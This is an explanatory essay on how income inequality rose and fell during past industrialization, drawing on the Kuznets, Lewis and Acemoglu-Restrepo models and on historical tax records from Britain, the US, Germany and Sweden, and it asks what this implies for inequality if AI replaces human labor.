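# What Past Industrialization Teaches About Inequality in an AI Transition

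## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Industrialization is a country's shift from living mainly from farming to living mainly from industry. It began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, spread to the United States and much of continental Europe in the nineteenth, and reached East Asia later. Structural transformation is economists' term for the underlying shift of workers and output from farming to industry and later to services. In many of these countries, the gap between rich and poor widened as factories spread, stayed wide for decades, and then narrowed in the twentieth century. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in the 1950s that this rise and fall might be a general pattern, since at first only a few workers move into better-paid industrial jobs and later most do. His hypothesis is called the Kuznets curve, after the upside-down U it makes on a chart.

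People now argue over whether this history should shape expectations about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers find it reassuring. Solon, in *The AI Revolution Will Bring Prosperity*, writes that "our only window into the future is the past", and Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, calls history "a helpful guide". The best evidence for their view is the long record of employment. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution*, notes that if each wave of technology since 1800 had added to unemployment, only a small, shrinking share of workers would still have jobs.

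That record is about jobs, however, and inequality can grow even when jobs are plentiful. Early industrial Britain may be an example. According to The Economist's *The Jobs Apocalypse* (2026), wages after inflation barely moved between 1790 and 1840, while capitalists earned vast profits. *The Jobs Apocalypse* does not blame the machines. It says historians now attribute much of the hardship to wars and trade policies that made food expensive, an argument that *Should We Fear an AI-Induced Jobs Apocalypse* (2026) relays.

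On the other side, the economist Anton Korinek thinks the comparison itself may fail. In *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary* (2026), a New York Times round table with David Autor and Natasha Sarin, Korinek said the "reassuring historical patterns depended on humans being needed to run the economy". Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* explains the reasoning. Before industrialization, land was scarce. Populations grew until most people had just enough to live on, and the lords who controlled the land held the power. Machines then loosened the limit set by land. Technology and capital began to grow faster than the population, which made workers scarce, and Korinek credits that scarcity with raising living standards in rich countries to roughly twenty times their earlier level. AI could end the scarcity of workers, because a firm that wanted more labor could build another robot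 or start another server farm. A worker's wage would then drift toward the cost of a machine that can do the same job.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had little to fear from machinery, but by 1821 he had decided that replacing labor with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers" (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*). Economists still dispute which view was right. Part of the difficulty, then and now, is that "inequality" covers several things that can move in opposite directions.

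### Measures of inequality

The Gini coefficient reduces a distribution of income to one number. It is the average gap between the incomes of every possible pair of people, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and, in a large country, almost exactly 1 if one person has all the income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives 0.42 for income in the United States today and 0.63 for South Africa in 2014, the highest figure on record for any country.

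A single number does not show where in the distribution the gaps lie, so economists also use top income shares, the fraction of all income that goes to the richest 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The choice of measure can matter a good deal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026) that American inequality has little to do with doctors earning half a million dollars a year and much to do with basketball stars earning 50 million and hedge fund managers earning 500 million. If so, most of the change will appear in the top 1 per cent's share, and the Gini coefficient, which gives weight to every pair of people, will move by less. Top shares are also useful to historians because tax offices kept records on the rich long before anyone surveyed the whole population.

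Both measures can apply to income at two stages. Market income is what people receive before taxes and government transfers, and disposable income is what they have afterwards. A pensioner who lives only on a state pension has a market income of zero and a modest disposable income. Inequality of disposable income can therefore fall because market incomes become more equal or because the state moves more money from rich to poor.

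AI could put pressure on both wages and the tax revenue that funds government transfers. Labor earns roughly two-thirds of all income, and taxes on that income probably supply an even larger share of government revenue, according to an interview in Conversable Economist's *AI Is Coming* (2025). If labor income fell, a government that funds its transfers by taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people came to rely on those transfers.

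### Wages, wealth and the split between labor and capital

Each of these figures reflects three separate facts about an economy. Wage inequality is how unequally employers pay different workers. Wealth inequality is how unequally people own capital, meaning the machines, buildings, land and company shares that produce income without their owner's work. The third is the split of national income between the labor share, which pays for work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. In rich countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel.

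An invented village of ten people shows how the three interact. All ten do the same job for the same wage, and one of them also owns every machine. In the first row of the table, the village earns 100 coins a year and the capital share is 30 per cent. In the second, new machines raise the capital share to 60 per cent but leave total income unchanged. In the third, the machines raise the capital share to 60 per cent and also double the village's output.

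| Total income | Capital share | Each of the nine workers | The owner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 7 | 37 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 60% | 4 | 64 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 60% | 8 | 128 | 0.54 |

Wage inequality is zero in every row, since all ten people earn the same wage. Inequality of ownership hasn't changed either, because nobody has bought or sold a machine. The Gini coefficient still doubles, because a larger share of the village's income now comes from the machines, which one person owns. In this village, the income Gini is always the capital share multiplied by 0.9, the Gini of machine ownership. If all ten owned equal parts of the machines, each would receive 10 coins in the first two rows and 20 in the third, and the Gini would be zero whatever the capital share. In the third row, the nine people who own no machines are better off than they were at the start, with 8 coins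 each instead of 7, even though the gap between them and the owner is much larger.

Real ownership is less unequal than in the village, but still very unequal. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American wealth at 0.75. If everybody's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise toward that number as the capital share rose toward 100 per cent. They expect it to go higher, because people of modest means hold much of their wealth in houses, which automation does little to make more productive. Company shares would gain, but 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that labor's share of American income was falling fast even before the AI boom, and that this is a bigger problem than it would be if all owners of capital were alike.

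Keeping the three facts apart helps with some of the arguments about AI. ITIF contends that if AI eliminated half of all highly paid jobs, such as those of lawyers and consultants, inequality would fall, because there would be fewer high earners and everyone else would pay less for their services. This is plausible as a claim about wages. Korinek similarly says in an interview with the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, that AI tools seem to help less experienced workers most, which could level pay. But Korinek adds that the same process could lower the value of human work overall and so widen the gap between people who live on wages and people who own capital. In the village, which is the extreme version of that outcome, wages are perfectly equal and the Gini coefficient is 0.54.

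Confusing wealth with income can also distort the history. An essay in Asia Times claims that British income inequality plummeted after the Second World War, with the richest 1 per cent's share falling from 70 to 15 per cent by 1979. But the accompanying chart plots shares of wealth. The top 1 per cent's share of income was much smaller and need not have changed in the same way.

### How easily machines replace workers

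Whether the capital share rises as a country adds machines depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* that when the elasticity is very low, a firm uses about the same mix of capital and labor whatever their prices.

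Hammers and hands are complements. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and the hands that can use them become more valuable. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, economists call the two gross complements, and accumulating capital raises the labor share. Checkout kiosks are closer to substitutes for cashiers. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to watch them. If most of the economy worked like that shop, the elasticity would be above 1, capital and labor would be gross substitutes, and accumulating capital would lower the labor share.

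Suppose the capital share is 30 per cent and capital per worker doubles, with no change in technology. The capital share falls to about 18 per cent if the elasticity is one half and rises to about 38 per cent if it is 2.

Most economists think capital and labor were complements in the industrial past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found quite consistently that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They infer that inequality from capital accumulation corrected itself, because the rich saved and invested, and the new machines raised the wages of everyone who worked with them. The economist Thomas Piketty instead thinks that capital has replaced labor quite easily for centuries, and that inequality fell in the twentieth century because of two world wars, economic depression and political reform. Trammell and Patel believe that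 Piketty is wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, since AI could turn capital from a complement to labor into a substitute for it.

The extreme version of that change is near-total substitutability, where machines can do almost every job people do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because computing power is limited. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers could in principle do all valuable work, and notes that it might still make sense to leave some tasks to people and save computing power for better uses. Even so, labor's share of income in Restrepo's model shrinks toward zero as computing power grows. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* is more hopeful, suggesting that even a mild preference for things only humans can provide might keep labor's share high, however capable machines become.

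How close AI is to this condition depends on the kind of work. GDPval is an OpenAI test of professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Tawil reports that judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a human's on this test 83 per cent of the time. In the same month, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects that take several days, matched the human standard on 4.17 per cent of them, though developers have released stronger models since. AI is further from this condition in work that is partly physical, and Korinek estimates in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive.

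Economists disagree about how much AI has already changed employment, and some doubt that near-total substitutability will ever come. ITIF flatly rules out robot plumbers, nurses and kindergarten teachers. Kishtainy is more careful, noting that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take over completely. A world that falls just short of near-total substitutability could look very different from one that reaches it. Trammell and Patel say that if people remain essential for some important goods, demand for their work would soar and the labor share might even rise.

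### When a precedent is informative

A past fall in inequality is informative about an AI transition if its cause would still operate under AI. Showing that inequality rose and then fell in many industrializing countries is therefore not enough. If scarce labor lowered it every time, twenty countries are no better a guide than one to an economy where labor is not scarce.

To apply the test, we work out what conditions the cause depended on. Economists call workers surplus labor when employers can hire them without raising pay, such as farm workers willing to move to a growing city's factories at the going wage. Once the factories have hired them all, owners have to compete for workers and wages go up. This can narrow inequality a good deal, but only while owners want more workers, and under near-total substitutability they could buy machines instead. An inheritance tax takes money from large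 estates whether or not anyone has a job, so at first sight it passes the test.

It may not pass so easily when we consider how the tax came about. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued, in work that Trammell and Patel discuss, that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to many workers who could easily organize. If that is right, a tax that democratic governments imposed on the rich also depended indirectly on the need for labor, and a population without that economic power might not be able to keep it. Trammell and Patel think this is too pessimistic. They say people can also have power because they are able to disrupt an economy, not only because it cannot run without them, and they expect that with some imagination a democracy could survive full automation.

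If Piketty is right that war caused much of the fall in inequality, then that part of the fall did not depend on labor being scarce. War might still reduce inequality under AI, but no government would choose it as a policy.

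## Models of why industrialization raised and then lowered inequality

Economists have offered several explanations for why inequality rose and then fell as countries industrialized, and the three models discussed here each give a different reason for the fall. Kuznets's 1955 model describes people leaving farms for better-paid work. W. Arthur Lewis's 1954 model describes what happens when employers run out of cheap labor. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, developed since the late 2010s, describes which tasks machines take over and which new ones appear for people.

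### Moving out of farming

Kuznets (1955), in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*, divided a country into agriculture and everything else, and assumed that people earn more on average outside agriculture. He asked how inequality would change as industrialization moved people from the poorer sector to the richer one, if nothing else changed.

The calculation is easiest if everyone within a sector earns the same. Say that each farm worker earns 1 coin, each worker outside farming earns r coins, and a fraction n of the population works outside farming. Average income is then 1 + (r − 1)n, and the workers outside farming receive rn / (1 + (r − 1)n) of all income. In a population with only two income levels, the Gini coefficient equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population, which here is n. Subtracting gives:

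Gini = (r − 1)n(1 − n) / (1 + (r − 1)n)

The Gini is zero when everyone or no one farms. In between, it peaks when the share of people working outside farming, n, reaches 1/(1 + √r), where r is the ratio of non-farm to farm earnings. If non-farm workers earn twice as much as farm workers, the peak comes when 41 per cent of people have left farming. The Gini is 0.133 when 20 per cent have left, 0.171 at 40 per cent and 0.089 at 80 per cent. If non-farm workers earn four times as much, the peak comes earlier, when a third have left, and is much higher, at 0.33.

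In this example, nobody takes a pay cut and the gap between the two wages never changes. Inequality rises at first because each worker who moves to the richer sector gets ahead of the many still in the poorer one, and it falls later because each new mover catches up with the many who have already moved. Inequality therefore falls only if the richer sector keeps hiring until it employs nearly everyone.

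Kuznets made his example more realistic by letting incomes differ within each sector. In a mild version, the poorest tenth of a sector's people receive 5.5 per cent of its income and the richest tenth receive 14.5 per cent, while in a harsh version the figures are 1 and 19 per cent. He measured inequality as the gap, in percentage points, between the income shares of the richest and poorest fifths of the whole population. The table compares two of his cases with the formula. In all three columns, average income outside farming is twice the farm average.

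| People outside farming | Gini, equal pay within sectors | Kuznets's gap, mild inequality in both sectors | Kuznets's gap, mild in farming and harsh outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.133 | 23.7 | 28.3 |
| 40% | 0.171 | 26.1 | 35.4 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 25.3 | 36.0 |
| 60% | 0.150 | 23.9 | 35.5 |
| 80% | 0.089 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

With mild inequality in both sectors, the gap rises and falls as the formula predicts, but by less, because the inequality inside each sector persists. With harsh inequality outside farming, the gap is much wider at the end than at the start, and the poorest fifth's share of income falls at every step, from 9.3 to 4.9 per cent.

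Kuznets thought this last case the most plausible, because early industrial cities contained both poor newcomers and the richest people in the country. But his income figures for the United States, England and Germany showed no such decline for the poor. He inferred that incomes within the cities must have become more equal, and that this was the main offset to the effect of the move from farm to city. He suggested that this happened partly because a growing share of city people had been born there, and they could organize and find good work more easily than new migrants from the countryside. In democracies they also gained political power, which brought laws to protect them.

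Accounts of the Kuznets curve often leave out politics. Ferreira, Moramarco and Peragine (2025), in *Economic development and inequality of opportunity*, set it aside "in the spirit of the original Kuznets paper" and explain the fall in inequality by workers moving into the advanced sector. Galbraith, Kanbur and colleagues (2025), in *Kuznets at 70*, trace the curve to both structural transformation and political pressure, which is closer to what Kuznets wrote. Kuznets described his paper as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation".

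Anand and Kanbur's *The Kuznets process and the inequality—development relationship* (1993) works out the conditions under which the movement of people produces a turning point for six common measures of inequality. According to Ferreira and colleagues, later studies offer partial support at best for Kuznets's idea, mostly from comparing richer and poorer countries rather than following single countries over time. They also cite economist Branko Milanovic's suggestion that new sectors keep replacing old ones, so that inequality moves in a series of "Kuznets waves" with no single peak.

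Some evidence contradicts the first half of the curve. Baymul and Sen (2019), in *Was Kuznets right?*, followed many countries from 1960 to 2012 and found that workers moving into manufacturing lowered inequality. The sector arithmetic predicts the opposite for a country that has only begun to industrialize. Perhaps factory jobs lifted people into the middle of the distribution, above farm laborers but well below landlords, whom the two-wage example leaves out.

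Economists also disagree about how well Kuznets's model fits China, which many observers regard as a textbook case. *Structural Transformation and Income Distribution* (Kanbur 2017) argues that Kuznets's paper still helps explain how Chinese inequality has changed. *Is that Really a Kuznets Curve?* (Ravallion and Chen 2021) constructs new measures of Chinese inequality back to 1981 and finds that Kuznets's model, combined with urban growth, explains little of how they changed. If so, a fall in Chinese inequality would need another explanation.

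### Why the rich did not keep pulling ahead

Kuznets's second reason to expect rising inequality was that the rich did nearly all the saving. In the United States, the top 5 per cent accounted for almost two-thirds of individuals' savings, and the top tenth for nearly all of them. Savings were also more unequal than the ownership of existing assets. If the richest 5 per cent own half of a country's assets but do two-thirds of its saving, their share of the assets will rise from a half toward two-thirds, and their income from those assets will grow with it. But the share of income going to the top had not risen, so Kuznets suggested four forces that might have held it back.

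Politics was one force that limited top incomes. Governments taxed inheritances and sometimes taxed capital directly. They also reduced fortunes indirectly, for example by allowing inflation, which shrank the value of bonds, and by controlling rents and interest rates. Kuznets believed these measures reflected a society's view of whether wide inequality was useful, and that as countries became richer, people would see less need for rich savers to finance growth. He thought this pressure would operate in a democracy even if nothing else held top incomes back.

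Another was family size. Richer families began to limit births before poorer ones did, so the descendants of the richest 5 per cent in 1870 made up a much smaller share of the population by 1920. Perhaps half or more of the top 5 per cent in 1920 must therefore have come from families that ranked lower in 1870 and had had less time to accumulate savings.

Kuznets also thought that new industries displaced old fortunes. The industry that had made a family rich would shrink relative to newer ones, and few families moved their wealth into each new field in time. This process limits the wealth of particular dynasties more reliably than it limits inequality because, as Kuznets conceded, the newly rich might be further ahead of everyone else than the previous generation's newly rich had been.

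Finally, the rich earned much of their income by working, as professionals and entrepreneurs, and he expected these earnings to grow more slowly than ordinary pay. An outstanding surgeon, for example, cannot easily pass on that skill to a child. Part of the general rise in pay also came from workers moving into better-paid industries, which people already at the top had little chance to do. This restraint on inequality would weaken if more of the income at the top came from capital.

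Kuznets could not say whether the four forces together outweighed the effect of saving, because he lacked the evidence to measure any of them. He concluded that the model gave no firm prediction about the share of the rich.

### When surplus labor runs out

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, Lewis (1954) asked how a country that saves 4 or 5 per cent of its national income comes to save 12 to 15 per cent. He too reasoned from the fact that hardly anyone except the owners of land and businesses saves much, but he concluded that their profits must grow as a share of national income. He attributed this rise in the profit share to surplus labor.

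Lewis had in mind countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, whose populations were very large relative to their land and capital. In such a country, a family of five might grow 50 sacks of grain a year on a small plot and share them equally. If one of them leaves, the other four work harder and still grow 50 sacks. That person was eating 10 sacks a year without adding to the harvest, and will take any job worth sufficiently more than that. Lewis thought that factories usually had to offer at least 30 per cent more than people could earn on the land, because living in a town cost more and people disliked giving up an easygoing life for a regimented one. He saw the same surplus labour among dock workers, street traders and domestic servants. In Barbados, domestic servants made up 16 per cent of the population. Population growth and women moving from housework into paid jobs would add to the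 surplus.

A factory owner can therefore hire at 13 sacks a year and keep whatever the worker produces beyond that. The owner spends part of the profit on new machines, hires more people to run them at the same wage, and makes a larger profit. In the invented example below, each factory worker produces goods worth 26 sacks. The farms always have 100 people, earning 10 sacks each, because population growth replaces everyone who leaves.

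| Factory workers | Wage in sacks | National income | Profits | Profits as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 1,260 | 130 | 10% |
| 50 | 13 | 2,300 | 650 | 28% |
| 100 | 13 | 3,600 | 1,300 | 36% |
| 100 | 20 | 3,600 | 600 | 17% |

In the first three rows, factory workers' pay does not rise. Workers gain only because more of them have the better job, and the owners receive the rest of the gains. If an invention doubled each factory worker's output, the owners would keep all of that gain too.

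The last row shows what happens after the surplus labor runs out, a moment economists call the Lewis turning point. As owners compete for workers, pay in the example rises to 20 sacks, and the profit share falls from 36 to 17 per cent although output is unchanged. Lewis believed this would happen wherever capital grew faster than population. He said little about how far wages would then rise, a question he thought economists had not yet answered satisfactorily.

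He also thought wages could rise before the surplus was gone. If no newborn replaces the person who left the family plot, four people share the 50 sacks and get 12.5 each, so the factory has to offer more. Food may become expensive if the farms cannot keep up with the growing towns. Farmers may get better seed and fertilizer, or factory workers, with help from a trade union, may come to expect a better standard of living.

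Employers therefore had an interest in keeping farmers poor, and Lewis thought governments had often served that interest. He accused every imperial power in modern Africa of impoverishing peasant farming by taking land, demanding forced labor, or imposing taxes that drove people to work for wages. In Japan, agricultural productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910, but landlords and the government took much of the increase through higher rents and taxes. This also held down factory wages.

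Employers facing scarce labor at home could look for surplus labor abroad. They could bring in immigrants, and Lewis thought free immigration from India and China would pull American wages down toward Asian levels, apart from the cost of moving and the usual premium over farm earnings. Trade unions in high-wage countries fought to restrict immigration for this reason. Employers could also invest their capital in a country where labor was still cheap, and unions were slower to control this investment. The turning point therefore raises wages only if employers cannot draw on another large supply of cheap labor.

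Karl Marx had argued that machines would keep throwing people out of work, so the surplus of workers would never run out. Lewis rejected this because the accumulation of capital had reduced the surplus in the past, and he said economists had therefore lost interest in what was possible in theory. This was a fair reading of the history available in 1954, but it means that the rise in wages in his model depends on the assumption that new capital creates more work for people than it removes.

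The model also deals mainly with how income is divided between wages and profits, which is only part of inequality. Lewis pointed out that the top tenth could receive up to 40 per cent of national income in overpopulated poor countries, compared with nearer 30 per cent in developed ones, and he blamed high agricultural rents. Profits in such a country might rise a good deal while the landlords' share fell, so the Gini coefficient could move either way.

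### Automation and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines, without assuming that new capital creates work. Automation lets machines take over tasks people used to do, while other technologies create new tasks in which people outperform machines.

Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share of income, so a technology can change total wages by changing either one. If an economy has ten tasks, buyers always spend a tenth of their money on each, and people do seven of them, labor's share of income is 70 per cent.

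| | Tasks people do | Output | Labor share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 7 of 10 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| One task automated, small gain in output | 6 of 10 | 105 | 60% | 63 |
| One task automated, large gain in output | 6 of 10 | 125 | 60% | 75 |
| A new task for people then replaces a machine's task | 7 of 10 | 125 | 70% | 87.5 |

Losing a task cuts the labor share from 70 to 60 per cent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Automation also makes the economy more productive, and a richer economy spends more on the six tasks that people still do. Total wages rise only if this effect is large enough, which in the example means output growing by more than a sixth. Even then, the owners of the machines gain more than the workers do. In the third row, wages are 5 higher than at the start and the owners' income is 20 higher. The last row includes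 the reinstatement effect, in which a new task restores the labor share. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) concludes that new tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor.

The textile industry went through several of these changes. Kishtainy describes how the spinning jenny, a machine of the 1760s, made yarn cheap. Cloth became cheaper, people bought more of it, and weavers' wages rose because nobody had yet mechanized weaving. Then power looms took over weaving, and hand-loom weavers were soon working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. On Kishtainy's account, displacement dominated the early Industrial Revolution. New tasks became important in the second half of the nineteenth century, and later technologies created jobs for engineers, telephone operators and, eventually, software designers. Over the long run, the effects of displacement and new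 tasks must have nearly balanced, or the labor share would not have been as stable as the economist Nicholas Kaldor found it.

This balance could be luck, but the pair's earlier paper, *The Race between Man and Machine*, offers a possible reason for it. In a simple version of its model, with capital fixed and technology determined outside the economy, automation reduces employment and the labor share and may reduce wages. In the full version, capital accumulates, and research can go toward automation or new tasks, depending on which is more profitable. When automation makes labor cheaper, firms have less to gain from replacing it and more to gain from finding new uses for it. Automation can therefore slow further automation, but only while there are new uses to find.

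Recent experience suggests that any such correction is slow. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the size of each effect from US industry data. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Their method measures how much of each effect an economy has had, but it is much less useful for predicting when new tasks will appear. It can therefore account for wages that stagnate for fifty years as easily as for wages that recover after ten.

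New tasks may not reduce every kind of inequality. If only trained engineers can do them, labor's share of income rises, but so does the gap between engineers and other workers, at least until more people get the training.

A country could go through the changes in all three models at once, as people leave the farms, surplus labor dwindles, and new occupations appear in the towns. But the models differ on why inequality would then fall. In Kuznets's arithmetic, it falls because most workers eventually move into the better-paid sector, and in Lewis's model, because labor becomes scarce. In the task model, workers recover their share only if there is still some valuable work that people do better than machines.

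## Income and tax records from the countries that industrialized first

Kuznets had very little evidence for the rising half of his curve. Nearly all his figures began in the 1870s or later, and most showed inequality falling. In the United Kingdom, the top 5 per cent received 46 per cent of income before tax in 1880, 43 per cent shortly before the First World War, 33 per cent in 1929 and 24 per cent in 1947. The bottom 85 per cent received between 41 and 43 per cent until 1913, and 55 per cent by 1947. In the United States, the top 5 per cent's share fell from 31 per cent in 1929 to 20 per cent in the late 1940s. In Germany, in the decades before 1913, the top 5 per cent's share rose from 26 to 30 per cent in Prussia, the largest state, but slipped from 34 to 33 per cent in Saxony.

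Kuznets called these results "preliminary informed guesses" and warned that a difference of two or three percentage points meant nothing in data this rough. By that standard, Britain had no measurable fall in inequality before 1913. He also worried about using a single year's income, because one bad harvest can put a comfortable farmer among the poor. Such accidents were probably more common in the past, so some of the measured fall may only reflect steadier incomes. He doubted that steadier incomes could explain a fall as large and quick as the American one.

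Simon Kuznets had only one set of figures showing inequality rising during early industrialization, and he did not know whether to trust them. They put the top 5 per cent's share of income in Prussia at 21 per cent in 1854 and 25 per cent in 1875. He conjectured that inequality widened from about 1780 to 1850 in England and from roughly 1840 to 1890 in the United States and Germany. Checking those dates requires records from before most governments taxed incomes.

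### How economists reconstruct old incomes

The only practical way to estimate a whole population's incomes for most of the nineteenth century is a social table. A researcher lists the classes in a society, such as landlords, artisans and farm laborers, finds the size and average income of each, and calculates inequality as if everyone in a class had the same income. The head counts usually come from censuses, and the incomes from whatever sources survive.

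This method ignores inequality within each class, so it tends to underestimate overall inequality. *Historical social tables* (Erfurth, Gómez León and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of classes matters by merging the classes in detailed tables for four countries into fewer groups.

| Country | Gini, 60 to 107 classes | Gini, 22 classes | Gini, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1901 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
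| Spain, 1900 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Great Britain, 1901 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Germany, 1907 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Spain goes from the second most unequal of the four to the most equal in the ten-class table, largely because that table groups farm owners with much richer industrialists. Tables from different researchers are therefore hard to compare unless their classes are similar.

Occupational tables also miss people who live on income from property. Friedrich Alfred Krupp, a steel magnate whom the *New York Times* described in 1887 as the richest man in Prussia, does not appear in an occupational census. Kuznets's British figures suggest that this omission matters. If the top 5 per cent received 43 per cent of income and the bottom 85 per cent received about 42 per cent, the Gini coefficient would be at least 0.45 even if everyone within each group earned the same, whereas the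 detailed British table for 1901 gives 0.43.

Tax records are better at capturing the rich. Tax offices usually published only the number of taxpayers in each income bracket, so researchers rely on a regularity in high incomes called the Pareto distribution. The average income of people above any high threshold is a roughly constant multiple of that threshold. If the multiple is 2 and the richest 1 per cent begin at five times the national average, they earn ten times the national average on average and receive 10 per cent of all income. *Top Incomes in Germany, 1871-2014* (Bartels 2018) uses this method and reports that it closely matches results from individual tax returns in recent years, when both are available.

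The main weakness of top income shares is that researchers have to estimate the country's total income separately, because tax offices knew little about people too poor to pay. If the top 1 per cent earned 18 coins out of an estimated 100, their share is 18 per cent, but if the estimate missed 10 coins that poorer people earned, it is only about 16 per cent. Tax records also leave out income the rich hid, and top shares do not show how everyone else divided the remainder. In the United States this last problem may be small. *Midcentury US Inequality* (2020) concludes that the split within the bottom 90 per cent was fairly stable around the middle of the century, while their combined share changed.

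Household surveys, which record all the income of a sample of families, became available in most countries only in the 1950s and 1960s. By then much of the fall in inequality had already happened. Tracing the whole curve in any of the early industrializers therefore requires combining different kinds of records.

### Did inequality rise with industry?

Inequality in England probably did rise during industrialization, but from a high starting point. According to *The history of inequality* (2021), the economic historian Robert Allen reworked the earliest English social tables and found a Gini coefficient of 0.54 in the 1680s and no change until the 1750s. Lindert and Williamson, who published a long history of American incomes in 2016, give 0.52 for England and Wales in 1759 and 0.59 in 1802. Those dates fit Kuznets's guess about when the English rise began. But he pictured industry disrupting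 a fairly equal countryside, and England's Gini was already above 0.5 before the factories. Holland's was 0.61 in 1732, higher than the 0.56 that Lindert and Williamson report for the Netherlands in 1909.

These are high numbers for societies that were poor by modern standards. Poverty limits how unequal a society can be, because people cannot live for long on less than subsistence. If average income is twice subsistence, a tiny elite can take at most half of all income, and the Gini coefficient cannot be much above 0.5. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) compares actual inequality with this limit in 28 pre-industrial societies. Growth raises the limit, so early industrialization made greater inequality possible, whether or not inequality actually rose.

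The American rise is much clearer. Lindert and Williamson built social tables for 1774, 1800, 1850, 1860 and 1870 that include enslaved people, counting only their consumption as income. On these figures the colonies were unusually equal. The richest 1 per cent received 8.5 per cent of income in 1774, compared with over 20 per cent today, and New England's Gini coefficient was 0.37. Inequality then rose steeply between 1800 and 1860 and stayed high but roughly level from 1870 until the First World War, whereas Kuznets had expected the strongest rise after 1870.

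Factories also can't easily explain the whole American rise in inequality. Before 1860, when most Americans still farmed, nearly every income gap widened, including those between city and country, North and South, skilled and unskilled workers, and free and enslaved people.

For Germany, Bartels merged the tax records of eight states that held 90 per cent of the population. The top 1 per cent's share of income rose from 16 per cent in 1871 to 18 per cent in 1913, a small rise for four decades of rapid industrialization, and the rest of the top tenth gained nothing relative to other Germans. The differences among the states were larger than this rise, with the top 1 per cent receiving around 30 per cent of income in the trading cities of Hamburg and Bremen, more than twice their share in Baden or Württemberg. This supports Kuznets's assumption that farming regions were more equal.

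Sweden is the clearest exception. Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado (2026), in *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation*, collected 232,000 individual income tax returns and estimated the incomes of people below the tax threshold. Between 1870 and 1950, the share of Swedish workers in farming fell from 72 to 23 per cent, and inequality fell too.

| Sweden | 1870 | 1900 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
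| Gini coefficient | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Top tenth's share of income | 54% | 48% | 37% |

Swedish farming was very unequal. In 1870, agricultural laborers made up more than a fifth of the labor force, and unpaid relatives on family farms made up about another fifth. By 1950 both groups had shrunk to a small minority. Bengtsson and colleagues found that falling inequality within each sector accounted for far more of the overall decline than the gap between farm and city did. Part of the measured decline may come from counting individuals instead of families. A farmer's wife who works without pay has almost no income of her own, though she shares the farm's, so a measure that pooled family income would probably show a smaller decline.

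Differences in how land was distributed at the start may explain much of the difference between these countries. Baymul and Sen point out that the assumption that the countryside is equal can fail where a few families own most of the land. Workers who left a family farm in New England gave up a place near the middle of the income distribution, while those who left a Swedish estate were already at the bottom.

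### The fall and the argument about its size

The fall in inequality is much better documented. The share of income going to the top 1 per cent dropped sharply between the 1910s and the 1970s in almost every country with data, and Lindert and Williamson call this the Great Levelling. In Kuznets's figures for Britain, the large changes came after 1913. British officials estimated income from work and income from property separately for 1911, 1937 and 1949, and *Comfortable, the Rich and the Superrich* uses these estimates to show that the rich lost ground mainly because their income from capital fell.

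Inequality was more erratic in Germany. The top 1 per cent's share of income rose from 18 per cent before the First World War to 23 per cent in 1917, as arms manufacturers earned large profits. It fell to 11 per cent in the 1920s, rose to about 17 per cent by 1938 under the Nazis, and returned to roughly its 1920s level after the Second World War. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Inequality moves in cycles* (2018) reports a similar swing in the Gini coefficient, from over 0.50 during the First World War to below 0.30. *Inequality in turbulent times* (Gómez León and De Jong, 2019) uses annual social tables for Germany and Britain to show that inequality in the two countries tended to move in opposite directions. In Britain, the decline in inequality was interrupted between the end of the First World War and the Great Depression.

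Economists agree that inequality fell in the United States but dispute by how much. The best-known series, by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, uses tax returns from 1913 onwards. It shows the top tenth's share of income falling from about 45 per cent in the late 1920s to about a third in the 1940s, then returning to its earlier level by the 2000s. Vincent Geloso and co-authors reworked the early tax data and found a lower peak and a gentler fall. Bengtsson and colleagues say that even under the revisionist assumptions, inequality was high in the early 1900s and fell drastically after 1920.

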